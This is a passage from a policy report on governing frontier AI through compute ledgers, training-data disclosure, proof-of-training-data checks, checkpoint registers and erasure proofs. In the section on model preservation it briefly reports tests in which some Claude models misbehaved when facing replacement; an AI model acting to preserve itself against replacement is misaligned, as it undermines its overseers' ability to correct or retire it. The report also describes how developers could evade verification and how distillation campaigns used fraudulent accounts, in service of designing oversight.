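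*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeated the exercise for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong.

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
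| MiniMax | Last quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on its video model, Hailuo, whose training cost Denain and Wu had to estimate very roughly. Excluding Hailuo's training lowers the share to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. This is an underestimate, because the R&D total still includes Hailuo's experiments.

These are shares of spending, and the shares of computation are probably different, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, between jobs and after failures. If final runs took 10% of the spending and ran at 40% utilisation, while everything else ran at 20%, the final runs would account for 18% of the FLOP.

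Anthropic's share-sale prospectus of October 2026 gives newer but less detailed figures. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude took at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and internal use. By the same method, that share was at least 51% a year earlier.

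Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it decides the split. Neither an investor nor a regulator can tell from the prospectus whether the $5.93 billion mostly paid for one large training run, thousands of experiments, or Claude writing code for Anthropic's own staff.

### A ledger for the whole company

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a breakdown that would answer that question. Their interest is in how far AI systems are taking over AI research, and one of their fourteen metrics is the distribution of a developer's compute, in FLOP, among seven uses:

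- pretraining;
- mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training;
- post-training;
- evaluation;
- experiments;
- internal inference, such as coding and research agents working for the company;
- external deployment, which is inference for customers.

They rate the metric's feasibility as moderate to high, because developers already track compute closely to control costs. Developers would still need to classify that compute. One program could label each job that staff submit to a cluster, and another could label the logs of internal agents and chats.

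The table below is a ledger for an invented company that has about 457,000 H100s, or 4 billion chip-hours a year, and twice as many chips in the second year. The FLOP column is calculated from the H100's peak BF16 speed and the utilisation shown. The first three rows cover only released models, and abandoned runs count as experiments.

| Use | Year 1, billion chip-hours | Utilisation | Year 1, FLOP | Year 2, billion chip-hours |
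| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 0.32 | 40% | 4.6 × 10^26 | 0.32 |
| Mid-training | 0.08 | 40% | 1.1 × 10^26 | 0.08 |
| Post-training | 0.40 | 20% | 2.8 × 10^26 | 0.60 |
| Evaluation | 0.12 | 10% | 0.4 × 10^26 | 0.20 |
| Experiments | 1.40 | 20% | 10.0 × 10^26 | 2.40 |
| Internal inference | 0.48 | 10% | 1.7 × 10^26 | 2.00 |
| External deployment | 1.20 | 10% | 4.3 × 10^26 | 2.40 |
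| **Total** | **4.00** | | **24.9 × 10^26** | **8.00** |

Between the two years, the company doubles its computing, and its own AI agents' use of computing more than quadruples. A regulator that received only the training totals of released models would see just the first three rows. Their FLOP rises by 17% at constant utilisation, so the company would look fairly steady.

The most informative comparison in Chan and colleagues' scheme is between internal inference and external deployment. Both grow as a company grows, but a rise in internal use relative to external use suggests that AI is doing more of the research. In the invented ledger, the ratio of internal to external use rises from 0.4 to 0.83. Something similar may be happening at OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, its researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling roughly every month.

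The ratio could also change for more ordinary reasons. A company short of chips might cut internal use to serve paying customers, and a more efficient model would need less compute for the same work. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest reading the metric together with others, such as the share of R&D spending that goes to compute rather than staff and other costs.

Developers would also need common definitions. In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts by running inference, but the purpose is post-training, so the compute could be counted as either. The compute used by an agent that designs an experiment, launches it and reads the results could also fit two categories. Without common definitions, two companies could do identical work and report different figures, or one company could move work between categories when one became politically awkward.

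It isn't clear whose compute to count. When Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude on their own clouds, Anthropic pays for the computing and books the revenue, but OpenAI has not paid for the computing when Microsoft sells its models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) follows each company's accounting, and estimates that this choice may change a developer's total by 10% to 25%.

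Outsiders can already estimate a developer's total compute moderately well, but they can't see how the developer divides it between uses. From OpenAI's disclosed power capacity, Epoch AI calculates that the company had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from its cloud spending gives 1.64 million.

Developers have a commercial reason to keep the split secret, since disclosing it would reveal their resources and plans to competitors. Chan and colleagues rate the metric as highly sensitive and suggest that governments collect it confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. They also warn that a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention.

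### What happened to a promise of 20%

A pledge OpenAI made in July 2023 shows why the definitions matter. The company set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and promised to devote to this work, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then.

OpenAI didn't say whether "secured" meant only chips already running or also capacity on order. It also didn't say whether the team would have a fifth of that capacity throughout the four years or a total equal to a fifth of it, which might come at 5% a year or mostly at the end. It gave no rule for deciding which work counted.

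The possible readings are very far apart. OpenAI later disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2023, and Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts. Taking the 2023 figure as the base:

| Reading of the pledge | Capacity for the team at the end of 2025 | Share of OpenAI's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has | 0.38 gigawatts | 20% |
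| A fifth of the 2023 base throughout | 0.04 gigawatts | 2% |
| A fifth of the base in total, spread evenly over four years | 0.01 gigawatts | 0.5% |

Many people assumed the first reading, but the words "to date" fit the second or third better. OpenAI could have kept its promise as worded while giving the team a tiny share of its chips.

The team didn't last long enough to test this. In May 2024 both of its leaders left and OpenAI disbanded it. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

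Nobody outside OpenAI could check the promise or the reports, because the company had published neither the compute total on which the pledge was based nor the amount the team used. The seven-way ledger alone wouldn't have been enough to check them, because safety and capabilities experiments would go in the same row. Checking such a pledge requires an agreed base in chip-hours and a second label on each job giving its purpose.

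### Regulating the company instead

If most of the relevant activity lies outside any one model's training, the law could regulate the developer rather than each model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose this for the most advanced AI. Their rules would apply to a company once it met a test, such as spending a certain amount each year on AI research and development or on compute. They compare this to financial services and insurance, where American regulators supervise firms because risky products change too fast to regulate one at a time.

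Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that a modern AI system may combine several models with other software, and that its abilities depend partly on how much compute is used to run it. Some risks also don't come from a particular model, such as a company mishandling a secret training method or an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems. Rules for a company's procedures can cover these risks, as well as models the company never releases. They would still allow some requirements for individual models within such a regime.

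A spending test also avoids most of the disputes over what to count. Spending on the teacher model, abandoned versions, synthetic data and purchased text all appears in the company's accounts, whichever model it helped. Companies already record R&D spending for budgets and tax, and Chan and colleagues consider it straightforward to separate compute from labour in those records. The test doesn't depend on the training method, so the shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning would not have affected it.

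A spending test would also cover a developer earlier than a revenue test. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute and had revenue of $1.16 billion, according to Tom's Hardware.

The main drawback of a spending test is that it would miss capable developers that spend less. If the threshold were $1 billion a year of R&D compute, OpenAI and Anthropic would be well above it, while Z.ai, at $216 million, would have been far below it in the period it disclosed. Yet by October 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Z.ai's spending has probably grown since, but a company that copies what works at the frontier can skip many of the experiments, as Denain and Wu point out, so its spending understates how capable its models are.

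A spending test is also harder to apply when the laboratory is part of a large corporate group. Google and Meta use AI chips for advertising, recommendations and cloud customers as well as frontier research, and Epoch AI hasn't found a clean way to separate these uses. A test that counted the whole group's spending would cover companies that run large recommendation systems but train no frontier models. If the test counted only the laboratory's spending, the group could decide which costs to assign to the laboratory.

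Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That matters little for rules on how those developers manage their risks, but a limit on total compute would need to cover much more than those five.

The revenue test in the American state laws is a step towards company-based regulation, but it matters only for developers that are also above the training threshold. A company with OpenAI's research budget, about $19 billion in 2025 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last year*, could keep every model just under 10^26 operations, use the rest of its compute for experiments, internal agents and long reasoning, and have no obligations under these laws. Applying the laws to developers that meet either test would close that gap. They would still cover a small company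 with one very large training run, and would also cover a large company whose individual runs no longer look exceptional.

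## How can training data be counted, and could it be capped?

The data spending in a company's accounts is a poor guide to how much data went into a model, because developers can download most web text for free. Measuring the amount requires counting the data itself, in bytes, documents, tokens in the dataset, or tokens processed during training. The result for the same model can vary greatly with the unit.

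### One corpus in four units

Suppose a developer downloads 4 billion web pages averaging 5,000 bytes of text each. It deletes copies and near-copies, which make up 40% of the pages. A program called a tokeniser then splits the remaining text into tokens, and the developer trains a model on the whole dataset four times. The table compares a tokeniser whose tokens average 4 bytes with one whose tokens average 5.

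| Measure | 4-byte tokens | 5-byte tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pages downloaded | 4 billion | 4 billion |
| Text downloaded | 20 terabytes | 20 terabytes |
| Pages left without duplicates | 2.4 billion | 2.4 billion |
| Text left without duplicates | 12 terabytes | 12 terabytes |
| Tokens in the dataset | 3 trillion | 2.4 trillion |
| Tokens processed in four passes | 12 trillion | 9.6 trillion |

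Documents are the least useful unit, because one document may be a single comment and another a whole book. Byte counts don't depend on the tokeniser, but they vary with the script. The standard encoding uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Hindi character, so a translation can take up far more bytes than the original. There is also no agreed definition of a near-copy, so the same download can produce datasets of different sizes, depending on how strictly near-copies are filtered out.

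The last row determines compute. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the four passes take 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP with the shorter tokens and about 5.8 × 10^24 with the longer ones, although the text is the same.

Reinforcement learning adds data that the model generates during training, which isn't in the original corpus. At 80 million generated tokens per update, as in the earlier reinforcement-learning example, a model writes 800 billion tokens over 10,000 updates, more than a quarter of the 3-trillion-token dataset. If the developer keeps only one attempt in 16, the model trains on 50 billion of them. The developer can estimate these figures before the run, but nobody can inspect the data until the model has generated it.

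### What developers must publish

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, however small and even if the model is open source, to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of this summary, which covers all stages of training and is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights.

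Providers only have to report the amount of each type of content as one of three broad ranges. For text, the ranges are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data portal. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom. An earlier outline by the AI Office (2025), the part of the Commission that supervises these models, had a field for the number of tokens or bytes.

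The invented corpus is in the middle range if the provider counts the dataset. If the provider counts tokens processed instead, the corpus is in the top range with one tokeniser and the middle range with the other. The notice refers to the size of the training data, which suggests counting the dataset.

The template asks for more detail about where the data came from:

- **Public datasets:** the provider names the large ones.
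- **Licensed and private data:** little detail is necessary, and the provider can describe a private dataset in general terms if its use isn't publicly known.
- **Scraped pages:** the provider describes its crawlers and the collection period, and lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small companies can list the top 5% or the top 1,000.
- **Synthetic data:** the provider names any models on the EU market that generated it, but needn't give the number of outputs.

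The Commission left the exact mix of sources out of the form to protect trade secrets. The AI Office can check whether a provider has completed the form correctly, and can fine it if it hasn't, but won't check whether the provider used particular works.

New models have needed a summary since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) had found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026. No major provider had published one, although many had released updated models. Their paper lists 242 checks of a summary's quality, including whether the information is accurate, which a reader can do little to test from the summary alone.

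Dataset sizes that some developers have disclosed elsewhere show how much the size ranges would reveal. Llama 3.1 405B (15.6 trillion tokens), DeepSeek-V3 (14.8 trillion) and Qwen3-1.7B (36 trillion) would all be in the top range. A reader who knew only that range and the number of active parameters could use the 6ND formula to calculate the minimum training compute. For Llama, that minimum is 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. For DeepSeek-V3, it is 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Because the top range has no upper limit, the reader could not tell whether DeepSeek-V3's actual compute exceeds the threshold.

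California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to generative AI systems that are publicly available in the state. The developer must post a high-level summary of its datasets, covering twelve topics (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). The topics include the sources, the collection dates and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material (Tech Newsday, *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, 2026). Another topic is the number of data points, which the developer may give as a general range. The law doesn't specify whether a data point is a token, a page or a book.

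xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued to block the law three days before it took effect. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the company argued that the disclosures would destroy its trade secrets by giving competitors "a roadmap" to its methods. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that xAI was entitled to sue but found its trade-secret claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. The lawyer Jason Loring (2026) stresses that the judge didn't rule the law constitutional. He decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

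xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July, CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by an AI policy group, expected a decision later in the year. It added that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

### Proving which data a developer used

Both laws rely on the developer's own account. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to test such an account, which they call proof-of-training-data. It works in five steps:

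1. Before training, the developer runs every item of data through a hash function, which produces a short code that changes completely if a single bit of the item changes. Together with a random number, the codes determine the model's starting weights and the order of the data.
2. The developer trains the model, saving checkpoints along the way. It then gives the checker the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints.
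3. The checker hashes the data again and confirms that the starting weights and the order match. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could start a false record from weights close to the finished model's, or invent data that steers the weights towards them.
4. The checker tests the model's memory. For a short time, a model predicts text it has just trained on unusually well. The checker takes 1% of the data declared for each stretch between checkpoints and compares the model's loss on it with its loss on text held back from training. If the declaration is true, the model's advantage on the declared text should jump at the next checkpoint.
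5. The checker measures how far the weights moved in each stretch, retrains any suspicious stretch and compares the results. They won't match exactly, because hardware adds some random variation.

Choi and colleagues estimate that the new tests, excluding any retraining, use 1.3% as much compute as the original training run. At that rate, checking Llama 3.1 405B would take about 400,000 chip-hours, or 1,000 chips for 17 days.

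Their main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They trained it for 18,000 steps on 491,520 tokens each, about 8.8 billion tokens in total and just under one pass through the dataset. They then simulated several kinds of false record:

| False record | What exposed it |
| --- | --- |
| Checkpoints from two runs joined together to hide earlier training | The weights jumped abruptly, and the later model had no memory of the earlier data |
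| Invented checkpoints between two real ones | The model had no memory of the data declared for that stretch |
| Training on undeclared extra data | The memory test missed it, but the weights moved unusually far and retraining gave a different result |
| Declaring data that the developer had not used | Too many of the declared items left no sign of memory, even when only 5% was unused |

Undeclared data matters most for a cap, because a developer over the limit would want to hide some of its data. In the experiment, the checker could detect data added to one stretch of training when it amounted to 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% more in computer code. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount added to a few stretches would escape detection.

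Retraining stretches at random is useful only if the hidden data is widespread. The GPT-2 run had 18 stretches, so retraining four of them would take 22% of the original compute. The checker would miss all the hidden data about 4% of the time if nine stretches contained it, and 78% of the time if only one did.

The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because a developer can't hash data that the model hasn't generated yet. It also can't detect a few copyrighted books or a small amount of data that plants a hidden behaviour. The largest model tested had 1 billion parameters, although the memory effect was stronger in larger models.

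Confidentiality is a serious practical problem because the checker receives the data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer might then disclose only hashes before the checks. The checker also needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run, or a way to have the developer repeat them under supervision. Choi and colleagues describe the method as an opening proposal and don't claim it is provably secure.

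### Would a limit on tokens work?

If the size of a model is fixed, a limit on tokens is also a limit on compute. A model with 100 billion active parameters that may process only 10 trillion tokens can't use more than about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in pretraining. But a developer that switched to 1 trillion active parameters could use ten times as much compute on the same number of tokens.

The next table shows how many tokens a developer could process before its model reached 10^25 FLOP.

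| Model | Active parameters | Tokens at 10^25 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 4.1 trillion |
| Invented model | 100 billion | 16.7 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 45 trillion |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 980 trillion |

No single token limit would suit all four models. A regulator could set a different limit for each model size, but that would be an indirect cap on compute.

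The effect of a data cap also depends on the unit. If the cap limited the dataset to 3 trillion tokens, a developer could still train on it four times and process 12 trillion tokens. A model usually learns less from each repetition, so this would only partly get around the cap. If the cap covered tokens processed, repeated text would count towards it, but the developer could change its tokeniser. Moving from an average of 4 bytes per token to 5 would fit 25% more text under the same cap.

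Better data selection weakens the limit further. A token of spam counts as much toward the cap as a token from a physics textbook, so a capped developer has a strong reason to discard the spam. It could then train a better model than a less selective competitor that used more data.

Synthetic data is even harder to limit. If a cap applied only to text written by people, machine-written text would be exempt. If it applied to all the text used in training, a developer could generate ten times as much text as the cap allowed, train on the best tenth and report only that. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, Thakur and Hausenloy warn that synthetic data could undermine data governance and compute governance.

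The main proposals for governing data therefore concentrate on its content and who has access to it. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, put forward five main measures:

- Writers and publishers could plant "canary tokens", distinctive strings that help reveal whether a developer has trained on their text without permission.
- Developers could filter malicious content out of their datasets.
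- Developers and data vendors could have to report on their datasets.
- Companies could improve the security of datasets and of the algorithms that generate data.
- Data vendors could have to check who their customers are.

None of these five measures limits the total amount of data. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) also rejects the idea that the largest models are the main source of risk, and favours regulating data and models together. The revoked US executive order did this in a simple way, by setting a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

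Rules about content avoid the problem of choosing a unit, but they are hard to verify. A small collection of dangerous material may matter more than a trillion tokens of ordinary web text, and proof-of-training-data can't reliably detect small additions.

### Nearly 200 million suspect exchanges

The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in 2026 raise the same problem of units. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those counts.

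| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 0.4 million | 20,000 |

A Reuters article in The Standard attributes the figure of "nearly 200 million exchanges" to Anthropic. The September report doesn't state a total, but its five counts add up to about 190 million. The counts cover different periods, so the totals are a poor basis for comparing developers. Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, even though DeepSeek averaged more than three times as many exchanges per day.

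Earlier figures can't simply be added to the September count either. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The September count also covers most of that period.

Anthropic doesn't give the average length of an exchange, which consists of a request and a response. At 1,000 tokens each, 190 million exchanges would contain 190 billion tokens, about 1% of Llama 3.1 405B's pretraining dataset. At 10,000 tokens each, which is plausible for long reasoning or coding tasks, they would contain 1.9 trillion tokens, or 12%. Even 190 billion tokens is over a thousand times the 150 million used in Tülu 405B's preference tuning.

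Some of these exchanges may never have become training data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges. Most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Z.ai over ten days were used to clean up outputs that Z.ai had already collected.

The total leaves out SenseTime because Anthropic gives no count for it. Anthropic accuses SenseTime of buying transcripts from vendors that had logged other people's conversations with Claude. A vendor can sell the same transcript many times, so even a perfect count of Claude's responses wouldn't show how many developers trained on them.

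The counts also come from a competitor of the accused companies. Anthropic says it identified the February campaigns from IP addresses, request metadata and other signs of shared infrastructure. Its head of threat intelligence called the resulting improvements "meaningful", but the company can't measure them precisely, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

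In July, before the September report, Moonshot denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and attributed it to changes in architecture. The report and Moonshot's denial could both be partly true, since a company can train on Claude's answers and still get most of a model's improvement from something else.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). In June, the Chinese newspaper Global Times quoted Tian Feng on Anthropic's earlier claims against a Chinese firm, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Tian called the claims an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and pointed out that distillation is common across the industry. He used to head a research institute at SenseTime,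 one of the companies Anthropic accused in September.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the outputs were valuable. People familiar with the companies told Reuters that stronger safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model and slowed Moonshot's development. A company that sells access to a model can count and refuse requests, which gives it more control than the owner of a public web page has. But one of Reuters' sources said that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

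## How can checkpoints and storage be accounted for?

Developers store both datasets and checkpoints, which are saved models. A developer can run, test, copy or further train any checkpoint, so a regulator who limits training may also want to know which checkpoints exist. Their size is easy to calculate, but it is much harder to tell how many there are, how they are related and whether the developer has really deleted one.

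### What a checkpoint contains

A computer that only has to run a model needs its weights, which take 2 bytes each in a 16-bit format. Resuming training also requires the records of the optimiser, the program that decides how far to change each weight. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, count 14 bytes per parameter for a model trained with Adam, a widely used optimiser:

| Contents | Bytes per parameter | Size for 405 billion parameters |
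| --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 0.81 TB |
| 32-bit master copy of the weights | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| Running average of recent corrections to each weight | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| Running average of the squared corrections | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| **Resumable checkpoint** | **14** | **5.67 TB** |

Training needs the master copy because many corrections are so small that 16-bit rounding would erase them. *LLMTailor* (2026) gives the same ratio, a checkpoint at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the system used at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The system's checkpoints also record the step number, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator and the program's place in the dataset. These take little space, but they would be needed to repeat the run exactly.

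A thousand resumable checkpoints of Llama 3.1 405B would occupy 5.67 petabytes (PB), or 5,670 terabytes (TB). That is 2.4% of the capacity of the 240 PB storage system that Meta used for Llama 3. At its sustained speed of 2 TB per second, the system could write one checkpoint in about three seconds.

Developers typically save a checkpoint every few hundred steps, according to *BitSnap* (2025). At 16 million tokens per step, Llama 3.1 405B's pretraining would have taken roughly a million steps. Saving every 500 steps would produce about 2,000 checkpoints. These would fill less than 5% of the store, so Meta could have kept them all.

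Checkpoints can also be much smaller than the table suggests. BitSnap shrinks the saved weights 16-fold and the optimiser's records twofold, which would bring the 5.67 TB down to about 2.5 TB. Han and colleagues save frequent "differential" checkpoints, which contain only the changes since the last full one and are useless without it. An inspector therefore couldn't work out the number of checkpoints from the number of bytes alone.

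### A register of checkpoints

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya gives example rules for an agreement between rival states. One would require developers to send at least one independent body hashes of every checkpoint and of the training data used between checkpoints. The developer would keep the files. If the body later demanded a file, it could check the file against its hash to confirm that the developer hadn't altered it.

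A bare list of hashes wouldn't show how one model led to another. To be useful for rules on compute and weights, each entry in the register would also need to give:

- the parent checkpoint, or parents if the developer merged several;
- the data and compute added since the parent;
- where each copy is stored and who has access to it;
- the date of any deletion, with evidence.

The table shows part of such a register for an invented family of models with 100 billion parameters. The sizes are for the weights alone.

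| Model | Parent | What the developer did | Compute added (FLOP) | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, base | None | Pretrained on 15 trillion tokens | 9 × 10^24 | 200 GB |
| B, coding | A | Fine-tuned on 100 billion tokens | 6 × 10^22 | 200 GB |
| C, medical | A | Fine-tuned on 50 billion tokens | 3 × 10^22 | 200 GB |
| D, merged | B and C | Averaged the weights | Almost none | 200 GB |
| E, compressed | D | Rounded the weights from 16 bits to 4 | Almost none | 50 GB |

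The parent column prevents double counting. D's history contains 9.09 × 10^24 FLOP, but adding the totals for B and C would count the pretraining twice and give 1.8 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold.

The hashes of the five models have nothing in common, so nobody could tell from them that E should behave much like D, while B and C have different skills. A developer could also change one weight of D by a trivial amount and get a new hash for what is in practice the same model. Reordering the units within a layer, along with the matching weights in the next layer, also changes the hash but not what the model computes, apart from rounding. A matching hash is therefore very good evidence that two files are the same, but a mismatch doesn't show that the models are different.

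Identical weights can have different hashes if the developer stores them differently. A large training run splits its checkpoint into many files, and the split depends on how many chips the run uses and how it divides the work among them. Wan and colleagues counted 34,794 cases at ByteDance over six months in which a job had to split a checkpoint differently, more than half of them for evaluations. ByteDance's older scripts wrote a new set of files each time. A register could avoid this problem by hashing the weights in an agreed order and number format, regardless of how the developer had split them into files.

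Some family relationships are easy to check. An inspector with B, C and the exact recipe could average the weights again, round them and compare the results with the registered hashes of D and E. Checking that B came from A would mean repeating some of the training, as in the proof-of-training-data method. E needs its own entry because, as Cankaya points out, exactly repeating a deployed model's calculations requires the weights in the number format the developer deployed.

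A register can't reveal a checkpoint that the developer never entered. Suppose the developer secretly fine-tunes a registered checkpoint on a banned dataset and compresses the result. The new file's hash isn't in the register, but this doesn't distinguish it from the billions of ordinary files in the store. An inspector who came across the file could link it to the original checkpoint by comparing their weights, because fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to their old values. However, the inspector would need access to both sets of weights, which the register was meant to make unnecessary.

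### Which checkpoints do developers keep?

A developer needs recent checkpoints to recover from a crash. It may also keep older ones to return to a point before training became unstable, test how an ability developed, or start several kinds of post-training from the same base. At ByteDance, evaluation jobs usually download a checkpoint soon after the training program saves it, and people seldom need it afterwards. Wan and colleagues nevertheless write that all checkpoint files must be preserved "for traceability". The company moves older checkpoints from solid-state drives to cheaper hard disks, in a storage system of hundreds of petabytes. A developer that works this way already has most of what it needs for a register.

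Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says the company will keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models deployed for significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on past models, users' attachment to particular ones, and the more speculative possibility that models have interests of their own. It also cites tests in which some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement. The promise covers models that Anthropic has put to use, so it wouldn't obviously apply to the thousands of intermediate checkpoints from a training run.

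Storing model weights is cheap, and Anthropic calls its promise to keep them a "small and low-cost first step". Keeping a model available to users is expensive because it occupies chips, and the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not promise to do the same for other models.

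The promise also ends if the company ceases to exist. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi suggests that Anthropic could arrange for someone else to take over the weights in that case and hold them until they are safe to release. A legal duty to keep weights could solve the same problem, and would preserve evidence for investigators who wanted to retest a model after an accident. The duties to secure weights in the EU AI Act and the American state laws don't require developers to keep them, since deleting weights is one way to secure them. But somebody could steal or rerun any preserved model, so a regulator would have to choose between keeping the evidence and removing that risk.

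### Could storage be metered or capped?

Developers can already meter their storage. Wan and colleagues record the size of each read and write at ByteDance, and how full the storage system is, to find faults and bottlenecks. A regulator could ask for the same figures, but would learn little about models from the total because weights are small compared with everything else stored.

The next table compares some of the things a developer might keep in 240 PB of storage. Training text is counted at 4 bytes per token and video at 2 GB per hour. The chat logs are for a hypothetical service that handles a billion exchanges a day at 5,000 bytes each.

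| Contents | Size | Share of the store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 4-bit weights | 0.2 TB | 0.0001% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 16-bit weights | 0.8 TB | 0.0003% |
| One resumable checkpoint | 5.7 TB | 0.002% |
| 15.6 trillion tokens of training text | 62 TB | 0.03% |
| A year of chat logs | 1,825 TB | 0.8% |
| A million hours of users' video | 2,000 TB | 0.8% |
| 1,000 resumable checkpoints | 5,670 TB | 2.4% |

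The year of chat logs takes as much space as more than 2,000 copies of the 16-bit weights. If the store grew by 1%, an outsider couldn't tell whether the developer had saved 400 more checkpoints or gained users who upload video. Encryption makes it even harder to tell, since encrypted weights look the same as any other encrypted data.

A cap on storage would have to be only a few terabytes to stop a developer from keeping several frontier models, and no company could run a large online service or train a model within that limit. A looser cap would mostly affect companies that handle images and video. It would also give developers a reason to delete old checkpoints or move them to rented storage elsewhere, and those checkpoints are among the best evidence of how they trained a model.

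A separate allowance for checkpoints makes more sense than a cap on all storage, but someone would still have to verify which files were checkpoints. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a data centre instead of the data stored there. Devices on every cable to the outside world would hash all the data passing through, and an auditor could later demand the original data behind any hash and have it checked in a secure facility. This is meant to stop developers from secretly taking out the results of undeclared work. A developer could still keep an undeclared checkpoint inside the data centre, but it would be much less useful there.

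### Proving deletion

Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in an index, and the data stays on the disk until something overwrites it. Even if a developer overwrites a checkpoint in front of an inspector, another copy may remain on the same machine. A developer could also encrypt its checkpoints and destroy the key, which is quick, but an inspector can't verify that nobody copied the key.

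A proof of secure erasure gets round this by filling the whole machine with data that the inspector can predict, which leaves no room for anything else. Most earlier methods required the machine to be completely cut off, because otherwise another computer could supply the right answers. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, show that it's enough for the connection to any outside helper to be relatively slow. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, used their approach in tests on NVIDIA H200 chips:

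1. The inspector sends the machine a short random number.
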